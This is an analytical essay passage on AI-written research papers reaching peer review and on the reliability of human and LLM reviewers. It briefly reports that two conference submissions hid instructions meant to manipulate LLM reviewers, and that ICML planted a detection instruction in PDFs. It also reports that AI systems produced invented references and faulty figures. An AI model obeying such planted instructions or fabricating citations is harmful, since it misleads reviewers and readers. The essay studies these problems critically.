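In 2025 Intology announced that a paper by its system, Zochi, had been accepted into the main proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. If the company's account is right, this is the strongest case so far, because the main proceedings are much more selective than a workshop.

The paper, which Intology calls *Tempest*, is about attacks on language models' safeguards. Intology reports that it received a final meta-review score of 4, which placed it in the top 8.2% of submissions. ACL had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before, so the paper was apparently not borderline. Intology submitted no other paper by Zochi to the conference. It says it thought this one was valuable enough to publish and did not want to burden the reviewers with more.

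People gave Zochi a research area, new ways of getting past safeguards, and the system chose its own approach within it. Zochi then designed the method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People drew the figures, formatted the citations and corrected small errors. Before submission, they reviewed the paper several times and verified all the results and code. After the reviews arrived, they responded to the reviewers and wrote the entire rebuttal without using Zochi.

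Intology nevertheless says that Zochi passed peer review "independently", which is hard to reconcile with a rebuttal written by people. Reviewers can change their scores after reading a rebuttal, as the ICLR figures show. Intology gives only the final score, which reflects the combined work of the system and its developers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the paper would have been accepted without the staff's rebuttal.

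Before ACL reviewed *Tempest*, ICLR workshops had accepted a preliminary version called *Siege*. Intology says that Zochi then improved the design and ran more extensive experiments, but it does not say whether the workshop reviewers' comments influenced the revision or who decided what to change.

The paper isn't end to end by the strict definition, because humans drew the figures. Drawing the figures seems less important than the checking and the rebuttal. The announcement mentions only minor fixes to formatting and writing, so people apparently checked the code without repairing it.

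Intology handled authorship differently from Sakana AI. Its staff remained the authors and took responsibility for the paper, and the company recommends naming AI systems in the acknowledgements rather than as authors. Intology mentions no prior agreement with ACL's organisers in its announcement. The company is the source for the score, the ranking and the description of who did what.

### Agents4Science

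Bans on AI authors give researchers a reason to hide how much they used AI. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe a conference they organised to try to address this problem. Each paper's first author had to be an AI system that had contributed substantially to planning, carrying out and writing up the research. People could be co-authors. The conference took place online on 22 October 2025, and more than 1,800 people registered.

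The organisers received 315 submissions and desk-rejected 62 that were incomplete. Three LLM reviewers scored each of the remaining 253. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 out of 6 went on to a human expert, who did not see the LLM reviews. The programme committee then considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions. About two-thirds of the submissions were about AI, and the rest ranged from mathematics and physics to medicine and economics.

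Authors had to declare how much of the work AI had done in developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiments, analysing the results, and writing the paper. For each of these stages, they chose one of four levels, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI. Papers with the highest level of AI involvement at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers.

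Bianchi and colleagues take this drop as a sign that better papers tended to involve more human guidance. The percentages correspond to about 59 fully AI-driven submissions and 7 acceptances, a success rate of roughly 12%, compared with 21% for all other submissions. If the fully AI-driven papers had done as well as the average submission, about 11 would have been accepted, and a shortfall of four could easily be chance. On a broader measure, the share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage barely changed, from 56.7% of submissions to 55.3% of accepted papers.

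The authors also rated the AI's share of the work themselves, and at a conference about AI authorship they had some incentive to exaggerate it. Still, their answers suggest that people found it hardest to hand over forming hypotheses and designing experiments, where human involvement was higher than in analysis and writing. Several complained that the models lacked creativity or expertise in the field, and others described faulty code, exaggerated claims and large numbers of invented references.

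Only eight of the accepted papers (16.7%) used a specialised research agent like The AI Scientist. For most of the others, people used general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini or Claude and decided for themselves how much to delegate. One accepted paper was based on a simulated job market in which LLMs acted as the employers and workers. According to the paper, AI did most of the work at each stage of the research. The human reviewer, an economics professor, called it "really interesting" and thought the results were well supported. Such cases show that AI-led work can satisfy an expert, but they do not show how often any particular system succeeds.

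An automated check searched the web for every reference in every submission. It found matches for all the references in 111 papers, about 44% of the total, and failed to match at least one in each of the others. The search can miss real but obscure sources, so the share of papers with hallucinated references may be somewhat lower than 56%. The organisers also caught two papers with hidden instructions intended to manipulate the LLM reviewers, and accepted neither.

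Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* (2025) publishes the reviews, scores and declared levels of AI involvement for both rejected and accepted papers, so outsiders can examine the failures. This is rarely possible when a company announces a success.

### How the three LLM reviewers disagreed

The organisers built their reviewers from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three had the same instructions, based on the NeurIPS guidelines, and rated papers from 1 to 6. To tune the instructions, the organisers tried them on anonymised ICLR papers and revised them to bring the scores closer to those of human reviewers. The models still applied very different standards:

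| LLM reviewer | Average score given | Average distance from the human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's average was almost two points above GPT-5's, on a scale that spans only five points. The correlation between two reviewers' scores averaged 0.48, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no relationship. The models' scores therefore agreed somewhat on which papers were better, but much less on how good the papers were. Averaging the scores helps because a reviewer that scores every paper higher by the same amount does not change the ranking.

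The distances in the last column cover only the 79 papers that experts read. They also allow a rough estimate of the experts' scores. Gemini could not score a paper above 6, so if the experts were nearly always stricter than Gemini, their average score must have been about 3.3 or lower, well under the 4 that a paper needed to reach them. On this estimate, the LLM reviewers passed many papers that the experts did not rate highly. The committee rejected 31 of the 79.

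Gemini's generous reviews included extravagant praise. One described a paper as groundbreaking and "technically flawless", but the paper's human reviewer thought the experiments were either unfinished or selected to show only the positive results.

The LLM reviewers were more useful for finding specific mistakes. In one submission, a reviewer found that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. In another, all three models found that the abstract did not match the rest of the paper; among other things, the paper named two different genes as its most important biomarker. One model and a human expert both criticized a transport study for covering only two overlapping lines in off-peak conditions.

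The human scores are an imperfect standard because each paper had only one expert reviewer, and experts often disagree. No expert read the 174 papers that the LLM reviewers had screened out, so the number of good papers among them is unknown.

### FARS and the test at *IEEE Access*

In all of these cases, people chose what to submit. Analemma, the company behind FARS, instead kept everything its system produced. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, report that the system wrote 166 papers on 67 topics in AI during its first public run. The developers suggested nine research areas and let it explore beyond them, and no one intervened once a project was under way. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a study of tools for supervising such systems, reports that the run began on 12 February 2026 and lasted more than 417 hours. The system averaged about one paper every two and a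 half hours, running many projects at once on a cluster of 160 graphics processors.

Volunteers then wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. Tang and colleagues conclude from them that FARS can produce work worth reviewing and occasionally strong papers, but that narrow experiments, weak methods and integrity problems recurred. These papers are a fairer sample of a system's output than three or four chosen manuscripts, because people had not picked out the best ones first.

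However, this was not peer review in the usual sense, because the developers recruited the reviewers and no venue was deciding whether to publish the papers. Two Analemma researchers are also listed as both authors and reviewers. With independent reviewers and accept-or-reject decisions, the exercise would have provided a success rate, which every other case lacks.

The journalist Benjamin Skuse later used FARS to test how a journal screens submissions. He arranged the test with *IEEE Access* and wrote about it in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*; 林 (2026) summarises the results in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題*. Skuse prepared two manuscripts on optical solitons, which are pulses or beams of light that keep their shape as they travel. The journal rejected both before peer review.

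For the first manuscript, Skuse used the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to write up a study that nobody had carried out. One of the journal's checking tools flagged 12 invented citations, and another could not verify 24 of the references. Gaetano Assanto, a specialist who had worked with Skuse before, thought the manuscript looked professional but doubted some of its physics.

FARS produced the second manuscript from a similar topic, and it did run computational experiments. Skuse removed the notice that disclosed its origin and put his own name on the paper. Jenny Mahoney, the journal's executive editor, found no invented citations. She said the journal would reject the paper because it relied heavily on preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. She also noticed meaningless labels and other oddities in the figures, which the checking tools had missed.

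The second rejection is weaker evidence against FARS than it first appears. Mahoney knew about the test and had reason to look closely. Citing many preprints is common in machine learning, where results circulate long before publication, and a system could easily learn to cite fewer. Optics was also an unusual subject for FARS, since Tang and colleagues had restricted its public run to AI research. The faulty figures are more serious because they suggest that no part of the system had checked its output. Neither manuscript reached a reviewer, so the test doesn't show how an expert would have judged FARS's experiments.

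### Acceptances in 2026

There is no confirmed case from 2026 of a conference main track or a human-reviewed journal accepting a paper that an AI system produced end to end. Nam and colleagues claim, based on AI reviews, that ScientistTwo's papers meet the standards of leading conferences. Restrictions on fully AI-written papers at venues such as ICLR and TMLR may explain the lack of confirmed cases as much as any limit on AI systems' ability.

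Workshops are more open to AI-written papers. AutoResearch 2026, a proposed NeurIPS workshop, included a track for research done mainly by AI agents. Authors would have to name the system, supply its logs, code and prompts, and disclose how much people had supervised it. Human chairs would make the decisions, with AI reviews available as a supplement. These rules would remove much of the uncertainty that surrounds Carl and Zochi. The organisers planned to notify authors on 29 September, but they published this timetable before NeurIPS had approved the workshop. There are no confirmed results from the AI-authored track. NeurIPS's *Workshop for Autonomous Machine Learning Research* (2026) is a separate event, scheduled for 11 December.

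The *Journal of Agent Research* published AI-written papers in 2026, but its editors and reviewers were also AI agents. The Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories spent 12 weeks, from August to November, working on alphaXiv, a platform for sharing and discussing preprints. They produced 936 papers, and one of the laboratories started the journal. People set the general directions and budgets, and afterwards had to sort through the papers to decide which results deserved attention.

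Unlike most human reviewers, the journal's agents reran a paper's experiments as well as reading it. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints, without knowing which were which. They gave the agents' papers higher marks for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10 against 7.00) and slightly lower marks for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). AI systems did both the reviewing and the scoring, so acceptance by the journal does not show that a paper would satisfy independent human experts.

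There are probably also cases that nobody has declared. Fortune (2026) reported that papers accepted and presented at NeurIPS contained fabricated citations. A fabricated citation suggests that an author used an LLM carelessly, perhaps only for the bibliography, and does not show that AI did the research. But if undeclared AI text can pass review for a main track, some entirely AI-written papers may have passed too, and nobody could count them.

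All the known formal acceptances date from 2025, except those in the *Journal of Agent Research*, whose reviewers were AI agents. The evidence for the 2025 acceptances comes largely from the developers, except at Agents4Science.

| System | Venue | Submitted | Accepted | Human part | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | ICBINB workshop, ICLR 2025 | 3 | None formally; 1 scored above the threshold before its withdrawal | Broad topic, selection at every stage, code checks; no edits | Sakana AI and Yamada and colleagues, with the organisers' cooperation |
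| Carl, first papers | ICLR 2025 workshops, including Tiny Papers | 4 | 3 | Related work, language, citations and formatting; varied by paper | Autoscience, through Buntz and Undark; Sakana AI disputes the standard |
| Carl, full-length paper | ICLR 2025 workshop | Not stated | 1 | Minor edits to citations and formatting | Autoscience, through Buntz |
| Zochi, *Siege* | ICLR 2025 workshops | Not stated | 1 | Not stated | Intology |
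| Zochi, *Tempest* | ACL 2025, main proceedings | 1 | 1 | Research area, figures, small fixes, checks of results and code, whole rebuttal | Intology |
| Various, mostly general-purpose LLMs | Agents4Science 2025 | 315, of which 253 complete | 48, about 7 of them fully AI-driven | Varied; authors graded themselves | Bianchi and colleagues, with public data |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | *IEEE Access*, arranged test | 1 | 0; rejected before review | Topic, prompts and assembly of the text | Skuse, through 林 |
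| FARS | *IEEE Access*, arranged test | 1 | 0; rejected before review | Topic; removal of the AI disclosure | Skuse, through 林 |

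## How much does acceptance by reviewers show?

An acceptance is evidence of quality only to the extent that reviewers accept good papers more often than bad ones. Two large NeurIPS experiments, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers, give a rough idea of how much more often they do, which helps in judging the acceptances of 2025.

### What reviewers check

Reviewers judge a paper mainly by reading it. NeurIPS and ICLR both ask them about soundness, support for the claims, significance and originality. NeurIPS sets a high bar for significance and originality when a paper's main contribution is a negative result, so The AI Scientist's manuscript about a failed training penalty would have faced stricter demands there than at ICBINB, which invited such results.

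A reader can assess from the manuscript alone how clear the argument is, whether the experiments suit the question, and whether the numbers in the text match those in the tables. Someone has to read or run the code, look at the raw results and open the cited works to find out whether the program did what the paper describes. Conferences don't require volunteer reviewers to do this, and NeurIPS and ICLR don't even require them to read the supplementary material.

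*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the NeurIPS 2021 review form. Reviewers could say they were "fairly confident" in their assessment while stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

Other fields have the same problem. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on mistakes in published statistics, notes that reviewers seldom have the data and analysis code, and would not realistically have time to check them if they did. Reviewers also often miss errors that are visible in the text. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, a reviewer found only about 2.6 to 3 of the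 nine major errors. The papers reported randomised trials, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, so reviewers were checking a familiar kind of study with well-known requirements.

Several reviewers together catch more errors than one. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of noticing any given error, they would find about 64% of the errors between them. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

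These gaps matter more when the author is an AI system. A person who writes a clear, well-organised paper has often been careful with the experiments too, so reviewers can treat good writing as a rough sign of good work. That sign is less reliable with an LLM, which writes fluently whether or not the experiment tested the hypothesis.

### SCIgen

The extreme case is a paper with no meaning. In 2005 three MIT graduate students, Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, wrote SCIgen, a program that generates random computer-science papers with graphs and citations. According to MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* page, it builds every part of a paper from a hand-written context-free grammar, a set of rules for fitting words and phrases into sentence patterns. The program has no model of computer science and runs no experiments, and its purpose is to amuse.

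MIT students sent two papers generated by their program, SCIgen, to the World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics (WMSCI), whose standards they already doubted. The organisers accepted "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy" and rejected "The Influence of Probabilistic Methodologies on Networking", according to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*. Both papers were nonsense, so the decisions were not evidence of their quality.

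WMSCI accepted SCIgen's "Rooter" explicitly as a non-reviewed paper, and there is no sign that any expert read and approved it. Yet people sometimes cite SCIgen as proof that a machine could pass peer review long before LLMs. At ICBINB, three reviewers read and recommended one of The AI Scientist's three manuscripts, knowing that some submissions came from an AI system. The other two fell short. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, but its review was still a much harder test than WMSCI's.

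In 2013, the publisher Springer and the engineering society IEEE removed more than 120 papers from their sites after a French researcher found that SCIgen had generated them, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*. Evidently, a respected publisher's name did not guarantee that anyone had read a paper carefully. So when a company announces an acceptance, readers have reason to ask how many people reviewed the paper and whether they could have rejected it.

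### Two committees for the same paper

Careful reviewers also disagree with each other. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, measured how much. They picked about 10% of submissions at random, split the reviewers into two groups, and had each group review those papers independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that forecasters on a prediction site guessed beforehand that the groups would disagree on about 30% of the papers. Cortes guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%.

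Beygelzimer and her fellow chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 with five times as many papers. The reviewers of a duplicated paper did not know that a second committee was also reviewing it. Its authors knew, and had to answer each set of reviews separately.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
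| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The third row shows how often two committees would disagree if they accepted papers by lottery. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, so two lotteries would disagree on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The actual committees disagreed less often than that, but they were closer to a lottery than to perfect agreement. About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again.

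Much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into the quality that all reviewers perceive in a paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively, so after correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

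In 2021 the chairs also asked the organisers who had handled the disputed papers what had gone wrong. The organisers called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. Four papers that one committee had accepted had a fatal flaw, so the chairs rejected them. This is a small number, but it includes only flaws that at least one committee noticed.

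Greater selectivity does not solve the problem. The 2021 committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention, and agreed on just three. On these selections, they did only 8% better than chance. A very high rank is therefore less informative than it sounds. This probably applies to Zochi's reported place in the top 8.2% at ACL, although nobody has run the same experiment there.

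Reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than important ones. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared review scores with citations and found no significant correlation among 414 accepted papers. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. Citations are a crude measure of value, but the pattern suggests that acceptance is better evidence that a paper isn't poor than that it is important.

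Both experiments took place at NeurIPS, and neither is recent. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimated the same kind of disagreement for ICLR from 134,912 public reviews written between 2017 and 2025. He modelled how much of each score reflected the paper and how much reflected the reviewer, then simulated two independent committees for each paper that had a final decision. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of decisions, with no reliable trend over the nine years. For the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, his method gave a disagreement rate of 21.9%, compared with the actual 26.6% (excluding withdrawn papers), so the true rate at ICLR may be somewhat higher. The estimate comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, but it is close to the experimental results.

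### One acceptance in three

Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts to ICBINB, and one scored above the threshold. If we count that score as an acceptance, and assume that each manuscript had the same chance of success and that the outcomes were independent, what chances are compatible with this result?

One acceptance from three papers is compatible with any true acceptance rate from about 1% to 91%, using the standard exact method for a 95% interval. If the true rate were 0.8%, three papers would produce at least one acceptance only 2.5% of the time. If it were 90.6%, they would produce one or none only 2.5% of the time. The interval applies only to manuscripts that people had selected, not to everything the system wrote.

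The result does not show that the system was worse than the workshop's human authors either. The workshop's overall acceptance rate was 70%. If three human papers each had that chance, the probability of no acceptances would be 0.3³ = 2.7%, and the probability of exactly one would be 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 18.9%. A typical group of three human papers would therefore have at most one acceptance about 22% of the time.

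Yamada and colleagues, who developed the system, also reviewed the three manuscripts internally and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the ICLR main track. Developers have an incentive to rate their own system's work highly, so this is fairly strong evidence that the system had not reached main-track quality in 2025.

### Many submissions, one success

The 2021 experiment can also show how easily a weak paper gets in. Apart from 118 withdrawn papers, one committee accepted 206 papers and rejected 558. The other accepted 99 of the 206 accepted papers (48%) and 96 of the 558 rejected papers (17%). Yamada and colleagues use these results as human error rates when they assess their automated reviewer, with 17% as the false acceptance rate.

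Suppose a developer sends five papers to a conference, all below the conference's standard, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting in. The chance that reviewers reject all five is 0.83⁵, or 39%, so the developer has a 61% chance of having at least one acceptance to announce. With ten papers, that chance rises to 84%.

These assumptions probably make acceptance look too easy. The 17% is an average over all the papers that a committee rejected, including many near misses, and a crude paper would have a much lower chance. If that chance were 3%, at least one of five papers would be accepted only 14% of the time. Papers from one system also tend to share the same weaknesses, so if reviewers reject one, they are likely to reject the others. But at a workshop, the false acceptance rate is presumably well above 17%, because workshops accept a far larger share of submissions.

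The calculation is a good reason to ask how many papers a company submitted. That number is unknown for Carl's full-length paper. If Intology is right that it sent only that one paper, repeated submission cannot explain Zochi's success at ACL.

### How likely an accepted paper is to be good

Even when a system submits only one paper, acceptance leaves some doubt about whether the paper is good, because the probability depends on what share of the system's papers are good. Suppose that 10% of them deserve acceptance, and that reviewers accept 48% of those and 17% of the rest. Out of 1,000 papers, reviewers would accept 48 of the 100 deserving ones and 153 of the other 900. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted paper deserved acceptance would be 48/201, or 24%. That is more than double the original 10%, but the paper would still probably be undeserving.

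The 10% is an assumption, since nobody knows what share of the papers from any of these systems is deserving. The share also depends on how well people select the drafts. With good selection, half of the submitted papers might be deserving, and an accepted paper would then have a 74% chance of being deserving.

The other two numbers need more caution, because "deserving" here means only that a second committee would have accepted the paper. That committee makes mistakes too, so some of the disagreement comes from its errors, and each committee may be more accurate than the 48% and 17% suggest.

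A simple model gives a rough idea of the committees' accuracy. In this model, every paper is either deserving or not, the share of deserving papers equals the acceptance rate, and the two committees err independently. To reproduce the 2021 results, each committee would have to accept about 68% of deserving papers and 12% of the others.

| Share of submissions that deserve acceptance | Chance that an accepted paper is deserving, using 48% and 17% | Using 68% and 12% |
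|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 39% |
| 30% | 55% | 71% |
| 50% | 74% | 85% |

The doubtful assumption is that the two committees make independent errors. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references, and both would be wrong. Similarly, if an LLM is good at producing features that reviewers like, such as polished prose or a long list of ablations, both committees might accept an AI-written paper whose central experiment is faulty. Reviewers would then be less accurate than assumed in either column of the table.

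### A fair comparison with human papers

Human authors also face inconsistent reviewers, submit repeatedly and announce their successes, yet an acceptance still counts for something on a researcher's CV. Yamada and colleagues call blind submission perhaps "the ultimate and fairest test" of their system's work. They have a point, because if reviewers cannot tell which papers the AI system wrote, their inconsistency affects AI and human papers equally. A difference in acceptance rates between large groups of each would then be informative, even though individual decisions are not.

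The groups would have to be very large, because inconsistent reviewing shrinks the difference in their acceptance rates. Suppose that 27% of the human papers deserve acceptance but only 10% of the AI papers do. With the 48% and 17% rates, reviewers would accept about 25% of the human papers and 20% of the AI papers. An experiment would need nearly 1,000 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing average scores would require fewer papers, since a score contains more information than a yes or no, but still far more than three.

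A fair experiment would also have to prevent the system's developers from choosing which papers to submit, though the system itself could choose its best drafts, as human authors do. The human papers should match the AI papers in topic, length and type of contribution, and ideally in the time and computing power used to produce them. Comparing an AI system's week of work with a student's two-year project wouldn't show how the system compares with a person given the same amount of time.

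None of the tests described so far met these conditions. ICBINB had too few AI manuscripts, Agents4Science had no human first authors for comparison, and no venue decided whether to accept the FARS papers. A proper experiment would also take a lot of volunteer labour. At three reviews per paper, 1,000 AI papers would require 3,000 reviews.

The largest comparison so far is observational. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, used software from Pangram, which sells AI-text detectors, to analyse about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. In 9% of them, more than half of the text appeared to be AI-generated, and several hundred papers appeared to be entirely AI-generated. Papers with more AI text had lower average review scores.

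This is evidence against the idea that fluent AI writing easily persuades reviewers. But the software detects only whether an AI wrote the text, which doesn't establish who did the research. An author may have used an LLM to describe their own experiments, or to finish a weak project in a hurry. Reviewers may also have scored papers lower because the style looked artificial, in which case the comparison wasn't blind.

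### Reviews written by AI

In the same analysis, Emi classified 15,899 peer reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. He also ran the software on reviews from 2022, before LLMs were in wide use, and it labelled none of them as fully AI-generated. This suggests that false positives are rare, though people who now work with LLMs every day may write differently from the reviewers of 2022. Pangram also benefits commercially if conferences believe they have a problem.

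If the estimate is right and AI-generated reviews are spread evenly, about half of all papers with three reviewers received at least one, as did 61% of those with four. Scores were also higher on average in reviews with more AI involvement. Emi concludes that some reviewers were delegating their judgement as well as the writing. The scores could also be higher because generous or hurried reviewers are more likely to use an LLM. Either way, an author can no longer assume that three people have read a paper accepted at a leading conference.

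ICLR responded by threatening to reject careless reviewers' own papers. The organisers said they would use detection software only to find suspicious cases, and would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML checked whether its 2026 reviewers followed its rules on LLM use. Reviewers had agreed either not to use LLMs at all or to use them only for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling any LLM that processed it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. People checked every match by hand.

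The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had promised not to use an LLM but had used one in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. For 398 of these reviewers, reviewing was a condition of submitting their own work, and the organisers rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. They also deleted the offending reviews, so some papers needed new reviewers. The organisers took no position on the quality of the reviews.

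ICML's 1% and Pangram's 21% are compatible because they measure different things. ICML's figure covers only reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs, and its trap mainly caught those who uploaded the PDF and copied the output. The method was public for almost all of the review period, so anyone paying attention could have avoided it. The 1% is therefore a minimum, and a very reliable one, since the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

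Some conferences now use AI reviews openly. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside at least two human ones. About one in seven of the committee members and chairs who answered a survey said that the AI review had changed their evaluation (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). A human committee's decision on an AI-written paper could therefore depend partly on an AI system's opinion of it. Anyone who uses acceptance to test AI ability will have to record whether a human or an AI system wrote each review.

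### Invented references in accepted papers

NeurIPS told its reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinated references, but some still reached the published papers. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, scanned 4,841 accepted papers. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 hallucinated references and gives the number of affected papers as 51, although a heading gives 53. Either figure is about 1% of the papers scanned.

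Some of these errors are hard to spot, such as a real title with the wrong authors, but others are easy to see. Two references listed the first author as "Firstname Lastname", and another credited a paper to John Doe and Jane Smith. At least 13 of the 100 references came from a single paper, whose reviewers could have found the problem by looking up a few entries.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in the result. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions. But GPTZero published the references, so anyone can look them up. A study by researchers with no product to sell suggests a problem of similar size. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. The researchers compared each citation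 with a database, searched by hand for those without a match, and found about 300 affected papers, or 1.7%.

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, because an author may only have asked an LLM to format a citation. That is a reasonable defence of the papers, but it doesn't explain why the reviewers missed the errors. Reviewers are probably even less likely to notice that a program tests the wrong hypothesis, since finding that out can take an expert several hours, while anyone can look up a reference in a minute or two.

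## Can AI reviewers judge AI-written papers?

Most claims that AI-written papers are improving, or already match accepted ones, rest on scores from LLMs. The evidence that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it searches for longer comes from an automated reviewer, and the comparison of ScientistTwo's papers with those at leading conferences relies mainly on AI reviewers. Using AI reviewers is practical, since hundreds of papers would require a thousand or more human reviews. But the scores are useful only if an LLM can tell good papers from bad ones, including papers that another LLM wrote.

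### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

Yamada and colleagues built their reviewer on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. A program extracts the text of a paper from its PDF and gives it to the model along with the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. The model lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper for soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall rating from 1 to 10, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It does this five times with the same prompt, and the reviews differ because an LLM's output varies from run to run. The same model then acts as area chair, with instructions to be critical and cautious and to look for consensus. It combines the five reviews into a meta-review with a final decision.

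The reviewer sees only the manuscript, not the code or experiment logs. It does not search the literature, so it can judge novelty only from what o4-mini learned in training. Yamada and colleagues chose this design to match what a human reviewer sees, so it can miss the same problems a human would. In the template-based language-modelling runs, for example, the system often leaked information about later text to the network, which made its predictions look impressively accurate. A reviewer with only the manuscript would not see the leak.

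### Same balanced accuracy, opposite errors

To validate the reviewer, its developers compared its decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. They also tested it on papers from 2025, whose decisions o4-mini could not have seen in training. Their human benchmark was the agreement between the two committees in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment.

Three measures matter here. The false acceptance rate is the share of papers rejected by the conference that the reviewer would accept. The false rejection rate is the share of papers accepted by the conference that the reviewer would reject. Balanced accuracy is the average success rate on the two groups:

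balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − false acceptance rate)]

A reviewer who rejects everything, or tosses a coin, has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary accuracy if every paper were rejected | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
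| False acceptance rate | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| False rejection rate | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Yamada and colleagues conclude that their automated reviewer performs about as well as humans, and its balanced accuracy does match theirs. But the last two rows show that it made the opposite errors on the 2025 papers. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, and accepted few of the rest. The automated reviewer would have accepted most of the papers that ICLR accepted, but also half of those that ICLR rejected. Overall, it would have accepted about 66% of the 2025 sample, compared with the 44% that ICLR accepted.

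The developers also report that their reviewer beats humans on the F1 score, by 0.67 to 0.49 on the 2025 papers. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are correct with the share of good papers it accepts, and ignores correct rejections. It therefore favours lenient reviewers, especially when many of the papers are good. Accepting every paper in the 2025 sample would have scored 0.61, so 0.67 is a modest result. The developers acknowledge that the ICLR and NeurIPS papers differ, which makes the comparison with humans inexact.

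### What the automated reviewer's acceptance means

A high false acceptance rate matters most when good papers are rare, which is probably the case for AI systems that write papers in bulk. Suppose that a system writes 1,000 papers and 100 of them deserve acceptance. With the 2025 error rates:

- The reviewer accepts 83% of the 100 deserving papers, which is 83.
- It accepts 52% of the other 900, which is 468.
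- The chance that an accepted paper deserves it is 83 / (83 + 468) = 83/551, or about 15%.

Acceptance by the automated reviewer thus raises the probability that a paper deserves acceptance from 10% to only 15%, compared with 24% for a human committee under the same assumptions. The automated reviewer would reject 449 papers, only 17 of them deserving, so a rejected paper would have less than a 4% chance of deserving acceptance. The reviewer is therefore more useful for discarding bad drafts than for certifying good ones.

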